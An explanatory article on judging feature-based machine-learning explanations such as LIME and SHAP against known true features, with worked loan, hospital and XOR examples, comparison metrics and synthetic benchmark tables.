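# Judging whether feature-based explanations are realistic: known data structure and expert knowledge as the standard

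## What would make a feature-based explanation realistic?

A machine-learning model learns from examples how to turn a set of inputs into a prediction. In a table of examples, each row describes one case, such as a patient or a loan applicant, and each column holds one feature, such as age, income or blood pressure. Many models are too complicated for a person to follow, so researchers in explainable AI build methods that summarise what a model did. A feature-based explanation summarises how much each feature mattered, as a list, ranking or set of scores. It can be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the model's behaviour over a whole dataset.

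Feature-based explanations are easy to produce but hard to check. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 conference papers that each introduced an explanation method. Feature importance was the most common type of explanation. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked convincing. About 22% ran a study with people, and fewer than a quarter of those studies involved experts in the subject. Comparing an explanation with the features that actually mattered is a stronger check, but it requires knowing which features those are.

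### One refused loan, two explanations

Take an invented lender whose model uses two columns: *D*, the percentage of income that goes on debt repayments, and *M*, the number of payments missed in the past year. The model computes

*s* = −5 + 0.05·*D* + 0.4·*M* + 0.02·*D*·*M*

where *s* is the log-odds of default, a rescaled probability that rises with risk. An applicant with *D* = 60 and *M* = 1 scores −0.4, which corresponds to a 40% chance of default, and the lender refuses the loan. American law obliges a lender to state its "principal reasons" for a refusal, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) explain in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, and the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender scored. If the letter has room for one reason, it could be the debts or the missed payment.

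The simplest method ranks features by the plain gradient, the slope of the score at the applicant's row. One more percentage point of debt would raise *s* by 0.07, and one more missed payment would raise it by 1.6, so missed payments rank first. But the ranking depends on the units. If the lender had recorded debt as a fraction of income instead of a percentage, its slope would be 7 and debt would rank first.

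LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also examines how the model behaves around the applicant. It makes many altered copies of the applicant's row, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, that gives the closest copies the most weight. The simple model's coefficients are the attribution scores, the numbers the method assigns to each feature. These scores would be close to the gradient's 0.07 and 1.6 if the copies were very near this applicant, but could differ if the copies were further away.

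SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In the version that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for refusal letters, the payoff is the gap between the refused applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile. The method switches the features one at a time from the reference values to the applicant's values, in every possible order, and averages the change that each feature brings. Suppose the approved profile has *D* = 20 and *M* = 0. Raising *D* adds 2.0 to the score if it goes first and 2.8 if it goes second, an average of 2.4. The missed payment adds 0.8 if it goes first and 1.6 if it goes second, an average of 1.2. The two averages add up to the full gap of 3.6, and debt is now the larger contributor.

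The approved profile serves here as the baseline, the value or sample that stands in for a feature when a method treats it as absent. The model cannot run with an empty cell, so something has to fill it, and the filling can decide the result. With a more typical applicant as the baseline, *D* = 55 and *M* = 0, the order flips back:

| Method | Score for debt | Score for missed payments | First reason |
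|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.07 | 1.60 | Missed payments |
| Shapley values, strong approved applicant as baseline | 2.40 | 1.20 | Debt |
| Shapley values, typical applicant as baseline | 0.30 | 1.55 | Missed payments |

All three rows are correct arithmetic on the same model and the same applicant, and the law doesn't specify which one to use. Its official interpretation gives two examples of how to find the principal reasons, comparing the applicant either with applicants at or just above the passing score or with all applicants, but requires neither.

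Integrated Gradients also needs a baseline. The slope at a single point can mislead, for example if a feature has already had its full effect and the curve has flattened. The method therefore averages each feature's slope along a straight line from the baseline to the actual row, then multiplies that average by the feature's total change. For the loan and the strong approved applicant, it gives 2.4 and 1.2, the same as the Shapley values, but the two methods can give different results on more complicated models.

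In medicine, a careless baseline is easy to spot. For example, a blood pressure of zero, a convenient default in software, describes a dead patient rather than a missing measurement. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) addresses this problem for methods that follow a path from a baseline, such as Integrated Gradients. It uses a generated healthy counterpart of the patient's own data as the baseline and derives that the attributions improve as this counterpart gets closer to the true one, which nobody can observe.

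Shapley values require one more choice, between interventional and conditional versions. Suppose the lender's table also lists how many credit cards each applicant holds, and that this number rises with debt but the model ignores it. An interventional Shapley value measures how the prediction changes when a feature is set to its baseline, so the number of cards scores zero. A conditional Shapley value measures how the expected prediction changes once the feature is known, so the number of cards receives a share of the attribution because it gives information about debt. The two versions coincide only when the features are mutually independent, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), and features in real tables seldom are.

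*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen et al., 2020) describes interventional values as true to the model and conditional values as true to the data. Neither was better in every case. On gene-activity data, where the aim was scientific discovery, conditional values recovered more of the true features than interventional values did when the model kept only a few inputs. Interventional values did better on a model that spread its weight over correlated inputs than on the sparse one. This comparison requires a list of true features, and where that list comes from is a separate question.

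### What could a "true feature" be?

Suppose a programmer simulates a table of hospital patients and labels a patient septic whenever their blood lactate exceeds a fixed level. The simulation also sends every septic patient, and nobody else, to intensive care, and records the ward in a separate column. Suppose a model trained on this table predicts the label from the ward alone, which is enough to predict it perfectly. A doctor who is asked what points to sepsis in the row of a patient the model has flagged names the fever and the low blood pressure.

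The programmer's rule generated the label from lactate, the model based its prediction on the ward, and a doctor would cite fever and low blood pressure. An explanation that attributes the prediction entirely to the ward describes the model perfectly but matches neither the programmer's rule nor the doctor's answer.

Each of these answers uses a different standard. A data-based standard takes the true features from the rule or process that generated the data. A model-based standard takes them from the model, either from its known form, as with the lender's formula, or from how its output changes when someone changes the inputs. An expert-based standard takes them from people who know the domain. Even one standard may allow more than one list of true features. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) found that some predictions of simple rule-based models, whose workings are fully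 known, have more than one correct explanation.

Even in a simple task, a model may not use the rule that defines its data. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a network that has learned to identify squares. The network may rely on the whole square, on the straight lines or only on the corners, and perfect accuracy does not show which. The paper therefore concludes that controlling the data is not enough and that a tester must also design the network.

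A model may rely on different features than an expert would. In a well-known example, an image classifier told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Nauta and colleagues point out that an explanation highlighting the snow scores badly when compared with an outline of the animal, even though it correctly shows how this bad classifier works.

### Fidelity and plausibility

Such comparisons test what researchers call fidelity, which is how well an explanation agrees with what the model actually does, and plausibility, which is how well it agrees with what people expect or accept. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of how researchers evaluate explainable AI, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) sorted the measures from 362 publications into 41 groups and listed seven qualities that a good explanation should have. In their 2025 preprint, they point out that an explanation lacks fidelity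 if it omits a feature the model used or adds one the model ignored.

The largest of the 41 groups, with 119 references, compares explanations with a dataset whose right answers are fixed in advance. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) says on the review's companion website that this comparison tests fidelity if the process that generated the data determines a unique rationale for each label. It tests plausibility if the answers come from human judgement or a rule of thumb.

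Comparing an explanation with the known rationale is informative about the model only if that rationale is unique. In the hospital table, lactate and ward both reproduce the label, so a comparison with lactate reveals little about the model. If the ward column and any other column that tracks the label were removed, a model with perfect accuracy could hardly use anything but lactate. The procedure assumes that accurate predictions imply the intended rationale, and DFKI concedes that synthetic datasets do not always admit only one. Human annotation is an even less reliable guide to the model, which may have learned a spurious correlation or a valid rationale that the annotators did not think of.

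Looking at an explanation isn't enough to judge it, as Dembinsky and colleagues show with a picture classifier that correctly identifies a bird. If the highlighted region looks sensible, the model may be sound and the explanation faithful, or the model may be flawed and the explanation may fail to show the flaw. If the region looks odd, the explanation may be faithful to a flawed model or unfaithful to a sound one. Someone who trusts what looks right reaches the correct conclusion in just one of these four situations. An expert who objects to "ward" in the hospital example has noticed something important, but can't tell from that alone whether the fault is in the model or in the explanation method.

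Terminology varies between papers, which makes results easy to misread. Nauta and colleagues use "correctness" for what the later review calls fidelity, and "coherence" for plausibility. They use "fidelity" for a weaker property, how often an explanation that can itself make predictions gives the same outputs as the original model. Matching outputs are only weak evidence that an explanation shows how the model reached them. Nauta and colleagues cite a theoretical result that for any classifier one can construct another with identical outputs on all the data but arbitrarily manipulated explanations.

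Others use "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the model, but that term is also imprecise. Shanklin and colleagues took three established measures of faithfulness and showed that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to the general requirement, which leaves open what an explanation claims, rather than to faulty measurement. A list of features might mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they suffice to produce it. The intended use of the explanation then has to determine which claim is meant.

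### The word "realism"

"Realism" is a more problematic term than either of these because it has no settled meaning in the literature on explanations. Nauta and colleagues list a measure called "perceptual realism" for methods that explain a classifier by generating new images. It compares these images with real photographs to assess how lifelike they look. *DISSECT* (2021) uses "realism" in much the same way and estimates it in part with a second classifier for telling generated samples from real ones. An image can pass that test without showing anything about which features mattered.

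The word "realistic" has a related use for counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to a row that would alter the prediction. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes the usual requirement that a counterfactual lie in a region where real data are dense, so that it is "realistic and feasible". Advising an applicant to halve their debts and double their income within days would not meet this requirement. Here "plausible" and "realistic" both describe the suggested row, not whether the explanation names the right features.

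The bachelor's thesis *Evaluating as a human* (Kapteijns, 2023) comes closest to the ordinary sense of "realistic". It proposed six criteria for explanations, to be tried on SHAP scores for text classifiers. One was realism, meaning that an explanation makes sense in the real world and is plausible. This requires human judgement, which Kapteijns reduced to marking the words closely associated with a class, such as "flood" in a classifier of texts about floods. People can do this once and reuse the marks. Whether experts or lay people mark the words, the criterion measures plausibility.

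It is more useful to define realism more broadly, as agreement between the features an explanation names and the features that truly matter under a stated standard. Whether an explanation for the septic patient is realistic depends on whether the true features come from the programmer's rule, the model or the doctor. Stefanowski counts the shortage of benchmark datasets with precise annotations of the expected explanations among the field's problems, so researchers who want to test realism often have to construct the standard themselves.

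## How is an explanation scored against a list of true features?

A list of true features can be a set (debt and savings matter), a ranking (debt matters more than savings) or a vector of signed magnitudes (debt adds 3 to the score and savings subtract 1). Each form needs its own kind of measure. A vector can be reduced to a ranking and a ranking to a set, but not the other way round, so if an expert has only ticked the relevant columns, an explanation's magnitudes can't be checked.

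The type of score an explanation gives also limits how it can be compared with the list. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists what makes two explanations disagree. Of these, 21 named different top features, 19 named opposite signs and 18 named a different order of features. But 24 said that raw scores from different methods, such as LIME's coefficients and SHAP's shares of a prediction, are not directly comparable. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) also avoids comparing raw scores, because LIME keeps only ten features by default, which generally makes each remaining score larger.

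### Two explanations of one prediction

Suppose a lender's model uses two of four columns. For one applicant, debt raises the risk score by 3, savings lower it by 1, and the number of credit cards and the age of the account have no effect. The standard is then (+3, 0, 0, −1), with a tie in the middle. Two invented methods explain the prediction:

| | Debt | Credit cards | Account age | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
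| Standard | +3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Explanation A | +2.0 | +0.3 | +0.1 | +1.6 |
| Explanation B | +3.0 | +0.6 | 0 | −0.4 |

Explanation A gives its two largest scores to the two true features, but wrongly shows savings as raising the risk. Explanation B gets both directions right and gives debt exactly the right score, but gives more weight to credit cards than to savings.

### Comparing sets

Let *T* be the set of true features and *N* the set that the explanation names. Then

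precision = |*N* ∩ *T*| / |*N*|  and  recall = |*N* ∩ *T*| / |*T*|

Precision is the share of included features that are true, and recall is the share of true features that the explanation includes. Most methods give nearly every column some score, so the tester has to decide which features count as included. If any non-zero score counts, both explanations have a recall of 1, and B has the higher precision, 2/3 against 1/2.

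Top-*k* agreement takes the *k* features with the largest absolute scores and divides the number that both lists share by *k*. With *k* = 2, explanation A scores 1 and B scores 0.5, so changing the cut-off has reversed the result. When *k* equals the number of true features, precision, recall and F1, which combines the two, are all equal.

Sign agreement is stricter because Krishna and colleagues count a shared top feature only if its sign is the same in both lists. With *k* = 2, both explanations score 0.5, because A has the wrong direction for savings and B leaves savings out of its top two. Once *k* is larger than the number of true features, the treatment of zeros affects the score. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats zero as a third sign. Under that rule, with *k* = 4, A matches the standard on one of four features and B on three.

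### Comparing rankings

Spearman's rank correlation replaces the scores with ranks and computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks:

*ρ* = Σ(*rᵢ* − *r̄*)(*sᵢ* − *s̄*) / √[Σ(*rᵢ* − *r̄*)² · Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)²]

Here *rᵢ* is the rank of feature *i* in the standard, *sᵢ* is its rank in the explanation, and the barred letters are averages. The result is 1 if the two rankings are in the same order and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

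In the standard, debt ranks first and savings fourth, from most positive to most negative. Credit cards and account age tie for second and third, so fractional ranking gives each the average, 2.5. The ranks are (1, 2.5, 2.5, 4) for the standard, (1, 3, 4, 2) for A and (1, 2, 3, 4) for B. For B, the numerator is 4.5 and the sums of squares are 4.5 and 5, so *ρ* = 4.5/√22.5 = 0.95. For A, the numerator is 1.5 and the denominator is the same, so *ρ* = 0.32.

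Without fractional ranks, if the software broke the tie by column order, B would score 1.0 with the columns as they are and 0.8 with the two unused columns swapped. Many papers give a shortcut formula, 1 − 6Σ*d*²/*n*(*n*² − 1), where *d* is the difference between a feature's two ranks and *n* is the number of features. *New allocation rule based on graph structures* (2025) notes that the shortcut applies when there are no ties. Here it would give A 0.35 instead of 0.32.

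Spearman's footrule, one of the measures in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025), is simpler. It adds up how many places each feature has moved, Σ|*rᵢ* − *sᵢ*|, so a lower score is better. A scores 4 and B scores 1.

So far B has scored much better than A on ranking, but only because the ranks kept the signs. Many researchers rank features by absolute size instead. Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) do so in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, noting that users usually see features sorted that way. The standard's ranks then become (1, 3.5, 3.5, 2), and A scores better than B even though it has savings counting against the applicant. A has a Spearman correlation of 0.95 and a footrule of 1, compared with 0.63 and 3 for B.

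*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses absolute scores for one of its models because the raw scores have no direction. When scores do have signs, *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) sensibly measures how often the signs differ before correlating the scores, and rejects explanation methods for which they differ more than 15% of the time.

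Unused columns can inflate or deflate a rank correlation. Suppose a table has 20 columns, of which two matter. An explanation that puts those two in the wrong order but gives the other 18 exactly zero has a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the standard, although the correlation on the two true features alone would be −1. An explanation that orders the two correctly but gives the other 18 tiny, unequal scores gets only 0.52. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP* leaves out features with zero scores to prevent the inflation, and Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues warn that the correlation can be deflated when a dataset has many unimportant features.

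Another remedy is to give the top of the list more weight. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026), which ranks training documents rather than features, rejects Spearman correlation partly because the bottom ranks dominate it. It instead uses the overlap among the top items and rank-biased overlap, which combines the overlaps at successive depths in the list with chosen weights.

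### Comparing magnitudes

Cosine distance treats the two lists as arrows and measures the angle between them:

cosine distance = 1 − Σ*tᵢeᵢ* / (√Σ*tᵢ*² · √Σ*eᵢ*²)

where *tᵢ* is the true score of feature *i* and *eᵢ* is the explanation's score. It is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Multiplying every score by ten changes nothing, which helps when two methods use different scales. A is at 0.46 and B at 0.04. Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the two lists, does depend on scale. Here it also favours B, by 0.85 to 2.80.

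SIM and Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) are common in research on where people look in pictures. *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023) applies both to explanations. They work on shares of a total, so for a table with negative scores the tester has to drop the signs and divide each score by the sum. With *pᵢ* for the standard's shares and *qᵢ* for the explanation's,

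SIM = Σ min(*pᵢ*, *qᵢ*)  and  KL = Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*)

SIM is the overlap between the two sets of shares, from 0 to 1. KL is 0 for a perfect match and grows as the explanation gives true features less than their share. The standard's shares are (0.75, 0, 0, 0.25), A's are (0.5, 0.075, 0.025, 0.4) and B's are (0.75, 0.15, 0, 0.1). B scores better on SIM, with 0.85 to A's 0.75. A scores better on KL, with 0.19 to B's 0.23, because KL depends on ratios and B gives savings less than half of their share.

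The KL formula divides by zero if an explanation gives a true feature a weight of exactly zero. The usual fix is to add a tiny constant. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) uses about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. If B had given savings a zero, that constant would produce a KL of 8.6, while a constant of 0.001 would produce 1.3, so the score would depend mostly on the constant. This is a problem for methods that keep only a few features, as LIME does by default.

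| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, any non-zero score | 0.50 | 0.67 | B |
| Top-2 agreement | 1.00 | 0.50 | A |
| Sign agreement, top 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie |
| Spearman, signs kept | 0.32 | 0.95 | B |
| Spearman, signs dropped | 0.95 | 0.63 | A |
| Footrule, signs kept (lower is better) | 4 | 1 | B |
| Footrule, signs dropped (lower is better) | 1 | 3 | A |
| Cosine distance (lower is better) | 0.46 | 0.04 | B |
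| SIM | 0.75 | 0.85 | B |
| KL (lower is better) | 0.19 | 0.23 | A |

Which explanation is better depends on what it is used for. An engineer deciding which two columns to keep would do better with A, while an applicant who wants to know whether more savings would help needs B.

### Does the choice of measure change real results?

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues scored explanations on 20 public tabular datasets. They used simple models whose log-odds are a sum with one term per feature, and took each term as that feature's true score. They compared LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance (LPI), which replaces a feature's value with values from other rows and averages the change in the output. LPI came first for logistic regression by Spearman correlation with signs dropped, averaging 0.55 against 0.50 for LIME and 0.40 for SHAP. LIME came first by cosine and by Euclidean similarity, but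 its lead on one of these measures was only 0.397 to 0.394, and the paper's tables are inconsistent about which one.

The ranking of methods also depended on how the researchers rescaled the columns before training. The results above are for standardised columns. With either of two other common rescalings, SHAP came first for logistic regression on all three measures, although the models predicted about equally well.

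*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) argues that the choice of similarity measure is a critical issue that the field has neglected. Its three-feature example doesn't show this. According to the text, cosine and Euclidean similarity favour a different explanation from Spearman, but with the numbers given, all three measures favour the same one. The experiment on 20 tabular datasets is much better evidence. For tabular data, Akhavan Rahnama leans towards rank-based measures, because users see a sorted list and because ranks can be compared across methods whose scores mean different things, but calls the best choice an open question.

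*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared two attribution methods channel by channel on physiological recordings. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity usually ranked the channels similarly by how closely the two methods' attributions matched, while Spearman correlation was more sensitive to small local differences, such as a slightly shifted peak.

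*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) has the clearest recent design. It simulates tables with known importance and scores each model separately on the set of important columns (F1), their ranking (Spearman) and the magnitudes (normalised error). It compares boosted trees with tabular foundation models, which are pretrained and use the labelled rows as context instead of training on them. When importance meant what a column adds beyond all the others, the foundation models were better on average at ranking and magnitude, but more often only matched the boosted trees at identifying the right set. Reporting only F1 would have missed much of that difference.

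### The blame problem

A low score doesn't show whether the explanation method or the model is at fault. In the hospital example, an explanation that correctly names the ward as the feature the model used scores zero against the programmer's rule. The low score then counts against the explanation method, even though the model caused it. Akhavan Rahnama calls this the blame problem.

The paper finds that most tests of explanations can't separate errors in the explanation from the model's own behavior. If a tester changes a feature that the explanation ranks as important and the prediction hardly moves, the explanation may be wrong, or the model may be handling an unusual input badly. Similarly, if an explanation disagrees with the rule that generated the data or with people's judgment, the model may have learned something else. Only standards taken from an interpretable model avoid this problem,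 because they describe the model being explained. But a method's success on a simple model is weak evidence that it will work on a complicated one.

One partial remedy is to score only rows where the model's prediction is correct and sufficiently confident. Fan and co-authors (2022) recommend this, according to DFKI's companion website to the review by Dembinsky and colleagues. A wrong prediction suggests that the model departed from the rule on that row, and an unsure one may be right by luck. Leaving out both makes it more likely that a mismatch comes from the explanation method.

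The model in the hospital example is always right, so every row could pass the filter and the blame would still be misplaced. Filtering also leaves the model's mistakes untested, and those are often the predictions people most want explained.

### Random explanations as a control

In the loan example, B's top-2 agreement of 0.5 is no better than guessing, because two columns picked at random from four will include one of the two true features on average. In general, the expected precision of a random pick is the share of columns that are true features. The same score would be well above chance if the table had 100 columns and still only two true features.

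*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for explanations of tabular models, includes a method that assigns random scores to features. One of its tests used HELOC, a table of credit data with 23 features, and took the coefficients of a logistic regression as the standard. The measures in this test included pairwise rank agreement, the share of feature pairs that the explanation and the coefficients put in the same order, and rank agreement, which counts a shared top feature only if it has the same position in both rankings.

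| Measure on HELOC | Random scores | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| Top-*k* agreement | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| Rank agreement | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.68 |

SHAP scores 0.60 on pairwise agreement, only 0.10 above random scores, and falls below random on rank agreement. These results are not enough to call SHAP inaccurate, because the coefficients are the same for every applicant, while SHAP explains one applicant at a time.

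A control is even more important for SIM, because its chance level is well above zero. For maps of where people look in pictures, Bylinskii and colleagues found that a completely uniform map scored 0.33 and a map from a single human observer only 0.38. The correct map for a different picture, a subtler control, scored 0.34. The same check can be done on a table by scoring each applicant's explanation against another applicant's standard. If the score hardly drops, the explanation has captured what is common to all applicants and little about this one.

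## How are tables built so that the true features are known?

Researchers who want to know the true features in advance usually make the table themselves. The recipe is much the same in every study:

1. Sample values for the features.
2. Choose a rule that turns each row into a label.
3. Record which features the rule uses.
4. Train a model on the rows and labels.
5. Run an explanation method on the model's predictions.
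6. Score the explanations against the record.

The model is trained on the rows and labels without access to the rule that generated the labels. The explanation method has access to the model but not to the record of the true features, so it can identify those features only through the model or by luck.

The MONK's problems, three small tables from 1991, are an early example of the first three steps. Thrun, Bala and colleagues (1991), in *The MONK's Problems*, used them to compare learning algorithms. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection of datasets, describes this as a first international comparison of such algorithms. Explanations were not the aim, but the tables suit the purpose because their rules are public. The data have six categorical columns and 432 rows, one for every possible combination of values. According to MaRDI, a portal for mathematical research data,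 the first problem labels a row positive if

(*a*₁ = *a*₂) or (*a*₅ = 1)

The true features for the whole table are therefore *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₅, but a single row can have fewer. A row with *a*₁ = 1, *a*₂ = 2 and *a*₅ = 1 is positive because of *a*₅ alone, while a row with *a*₁ = *a*₂ = 1 and *a*₅ = 3 is positive because of *a*₁ and *a*₂. We judge global explanations against the list for the whole table, called the global truth, and local explanations against the list for each row, called the row-level truth.

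Copying the names out of the formula can also mislead. OpenML, a site for sharing datasets, gives the rule of the third problem as

(*a*₅ = 3 and *a*₄ = 1) or (*a*₅ ≠ 4 and *a*₂ ≠ 3)

Here *a*₄ appears alongside *a*₂ and *a*₅ but matters less, since changing it can alter the label in only 36 of the 432 rows. A model that ignored it could still get 420 rows right. In the training set, 5% of the labels are deliberately wrong, which is more than the 3% of rows that such a model would misclassify. A tester who counted *a*₄ as a true feature in every row would penalise explanations for leaving out a column that usually has no effect.

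### Familiar tables have no such rule

Many papers test explanation methods on well-known real tables instead of constructed ones. Iris, one of the most popular, lists the length and width of the petals and sepals of 150 flowers from three species. People who have worked with it believe that the petals matter, because petal measurements separate the species well. But the species labels came from botanical identification, not from a rule applied to the four columns. Petal length and petal width also rise together so closely that a model can do well with either. If an explanation names only petal length, common belief about Iris isn't enough to judge whether the explanation is right.

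The same problem affects Adult, a census table for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. Education and working hours are only sensible guesses about what a good model would use. Imitating a real table doesn't solve this. In *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out that methods that only mimic a dataset's statistics lack the function that links the features to the label, so they provide no true explanation.

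### Weights as the answer

The simplest rule gives each feature a weight and adds the results up. Cortez and Embrechts (2013), in *Using sensitivity analysis and visualization techniques to open black box data mining models*, made ten synthetic tables, five for regression and five for classification. They used them to test measures of input importance on four kinds of model: neural networks, support vector machines, random forests and decision trees. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, reproduce the rule of one classification table, called ssin-2c. It labels a row positive if

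0.5·sin(π*x*₁/2) + 0.25·sin(π*x*₂/2) + 0.125·sin(π*x*₃/2) > 0.6

Each weight is half the one before, so *x*₁ should rank first in a global explanation, *x*₂ second and *x*₃ third.

*Explanations Go Linear* (2025) also used this ranking to judge local explanations. It scored every explained row of ssin-2c against the same importance values, 4, 2, 1 and 0, with the zero for a column that the rule ignores. For two other tables of this family, it used 3, 3, 1 and 0 throughout. This is convenient, but it can mark a correct local explanation as wrong. Take a row with *x*₁ = 0.95, *x*₂ = 0.2 and *x*₃ = 0.5:

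| | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed importance values | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Contribution to the sum, compared with zero | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Slope of the sum at this row | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

The sum is 0.66, so the label is positive. Most of the sum comes from *x*₁, but the sine curve has flattened there, so a small further change in *x*₁ would have little effect. A local explanation could reasonably report either contributions or slopes, and neither follows the fixed order. With the ignored column included, the Spearman correlation with the fixed values would be 0.8 for a perfect list of contributions and 0.4 for a perfect list of slopes.

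Miró-Nicolau and colleagues likewise criticize several earlier benchmarks for judging local methods against a global truth. A fixed vector is a fair standard for local explanations only if the rule is linear and the explanations report slopes. Even with a linear rule, a feature's contribution varies from row to row because it depends on how far the feature's value is from the baseline.

### One XOR row by hand

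Some features matter only in combination, and a rule that adds up separate effects can't test whether a method recognises them. The simplest such combination is exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Tritscher, Ring and colleagues (2020) tested eight explainable AI (XAI) methods on XOR and other Boolean rules in *Evaluation of Post-hoc XAI Approaches Through Synthetic Tabular Data*. The tables are available from the University of Würzburg's *XAI Evaluation Datasets* page. Each has 12 columns of zeros and ones and 2¹² = 4,096 rows, one for each possible combination. The first columns determine the label and the rest are irrelevant. An extra column named "explanation" lists the relevant features for each row.

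To decide which features are relevant, Tritscher and colleagues adapted the idea of influence from the theory of Boolean functions, where a feature is decisive at a given row if flipping it alone changes the output. In the XOR table, a row with *f*₁ = 1 and *f*₂ = 0 has the label 1. Changing *f*₁ to 0 makes both inputs 0, and changing *f*₂ to 1 makes both inputs 1, so either change turns the label to 0. Flipping any of the other ten columns does not change the label. By this test, *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the true features for all 4,096 rows.

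Suppose a network has learned the rule perfectly. Whether an explanation finds both features still depends on how the method makes its comparisons.

With the whole table as the baseline, the average prediction is 0.5. Learning only that *f*₁ = 1 leaves it at 0.5, because *f*₂ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Learning *f*₂ as well raises it to 1. In either order, the first feature adds nothing and the second adds 0.5, so each feature correctly gets a Shapley value of 0.25.

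With a row of zeros as the baseline, the prediction starts at 0. Setting *f*₁ to 1 raises it to 1. Setting *f*₂ to 0 changes nothing, because it was already 0. The Shapley values are therefore 1 for *f*₁ and 0 for *f*₂, so the explanation misses *f*₂, a true feature.

LIME's result depends on how much more weight it gives to copies close to the original. If all copies have the same weight, every feature's coefficient in the best linear fit to XOR is zero, so random variation in the sample decides the ranking. If each flipped feature halves a copy's weight, the coefficients for keeping *f*₁ and *f*₂ at their original values are both 1/3.

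| Method | Score for *f*₁ | Score for *f*₂ | Finds both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, whole table as baseline | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Shapley values, row of zeros as baseline | 1 | 0 | No |
| Linear fit, all copies weighted equally | 0 | 0 | No |
| Linear fit, weight halved with each flip | 0.33 | 0.33 | Yes |

In the experiments, many of the eight methods failed on XOR, according to the University of Würzburg's *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a summary by the research group. Most did better on linear Boolean functions, but their performance fell quickly and consistently as the functions became more complex. These results cover only the methods and settings of 2020. The hand calculation suggests that some such failures are caused by a particular setting, such as a baseline of zeros, and would disappear with a different one.

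A complete Boolean table contains every possible row, so a network that labels all 4,096 rows correctly computes the same function as the rule. Flipping a feature then has the same effect on both, and the data-based and model-based standards agree. This can't be checked as thoroughly when the columns hold continuous numbers.

### Controlling how the columns are related

The columns of a complete Boolean table are exactly independent, unlike those of most real tables. Barr and colleagues used copulas to control the dependence between columns. A copula describes this dependence separately from how the values in each column are distributed, so a tester can raise the correlation between columns without changing those distributions.

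Their tables have three kinds of column: informative, redundant and nuisance. The researchers label each row by putting its informative columns into a formula, converting the result to a probability and applying a threshold. Redundant columns are weighted sums of the informative ones, with random weights. Nuisance columns are random numbers unrelated to anything, so a feature that scores below them is suspect.

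In the first of three examples used to test SHAP, the outcome depended on column *x*₁ but not on column *x*₂. A logistic regression trained on part of the 1,000 rows learned coefficients of 11.98 for *x*₁ and 0.04 for *x*₂, and SHAP's scores for *x*₁ were about a hundred times larger than those for *x*₂.

The second example used the formula

*y* = cos(*x*₁²·π/180) − sin(*x*₂·π/180) + *x*₁·*x*₂

with both columns between −1 and 1. This looks more complicated than it is. The factor π/180 treats the values as degrees, and an angle of one degree hardly moves a sine or cosine. The cosine term always lies between 0.9998 and 1, and the sine term between −0.02 and 0.02. Almost everything depends on the product *x*₁·*x*₂, which makes the rule a smooth relative of XOR. A tester who took the three terms at face value, each with a coefficient of the same size, would record a truth that is badly wrong.

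When Barr and colleagues raised the correlation between the two columns from 0 to 0.5, SHAP's scores shrank, although the formula was unchanged. They then kept the network trained on correlated data but gave SHAP the uncorrelated rows as its baseline, and the scores returned almost to their earlier pattern. The scores had therefore shrunk because of the baseline rather than because the network had learned a different rule.

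The third example added two redundant and two nuisance columns and trained a new network. SHAP's scores changed considerably, and adding up the groups' scores did not restore the earlier values. The labels still came from the same formula, but the network could now get some of the same information from the redundant columns. Barr and colleagues therefore offer their formulas as ground truth for global explanations, and for explanations of individual rows only in some cases where the model has only informative columns.

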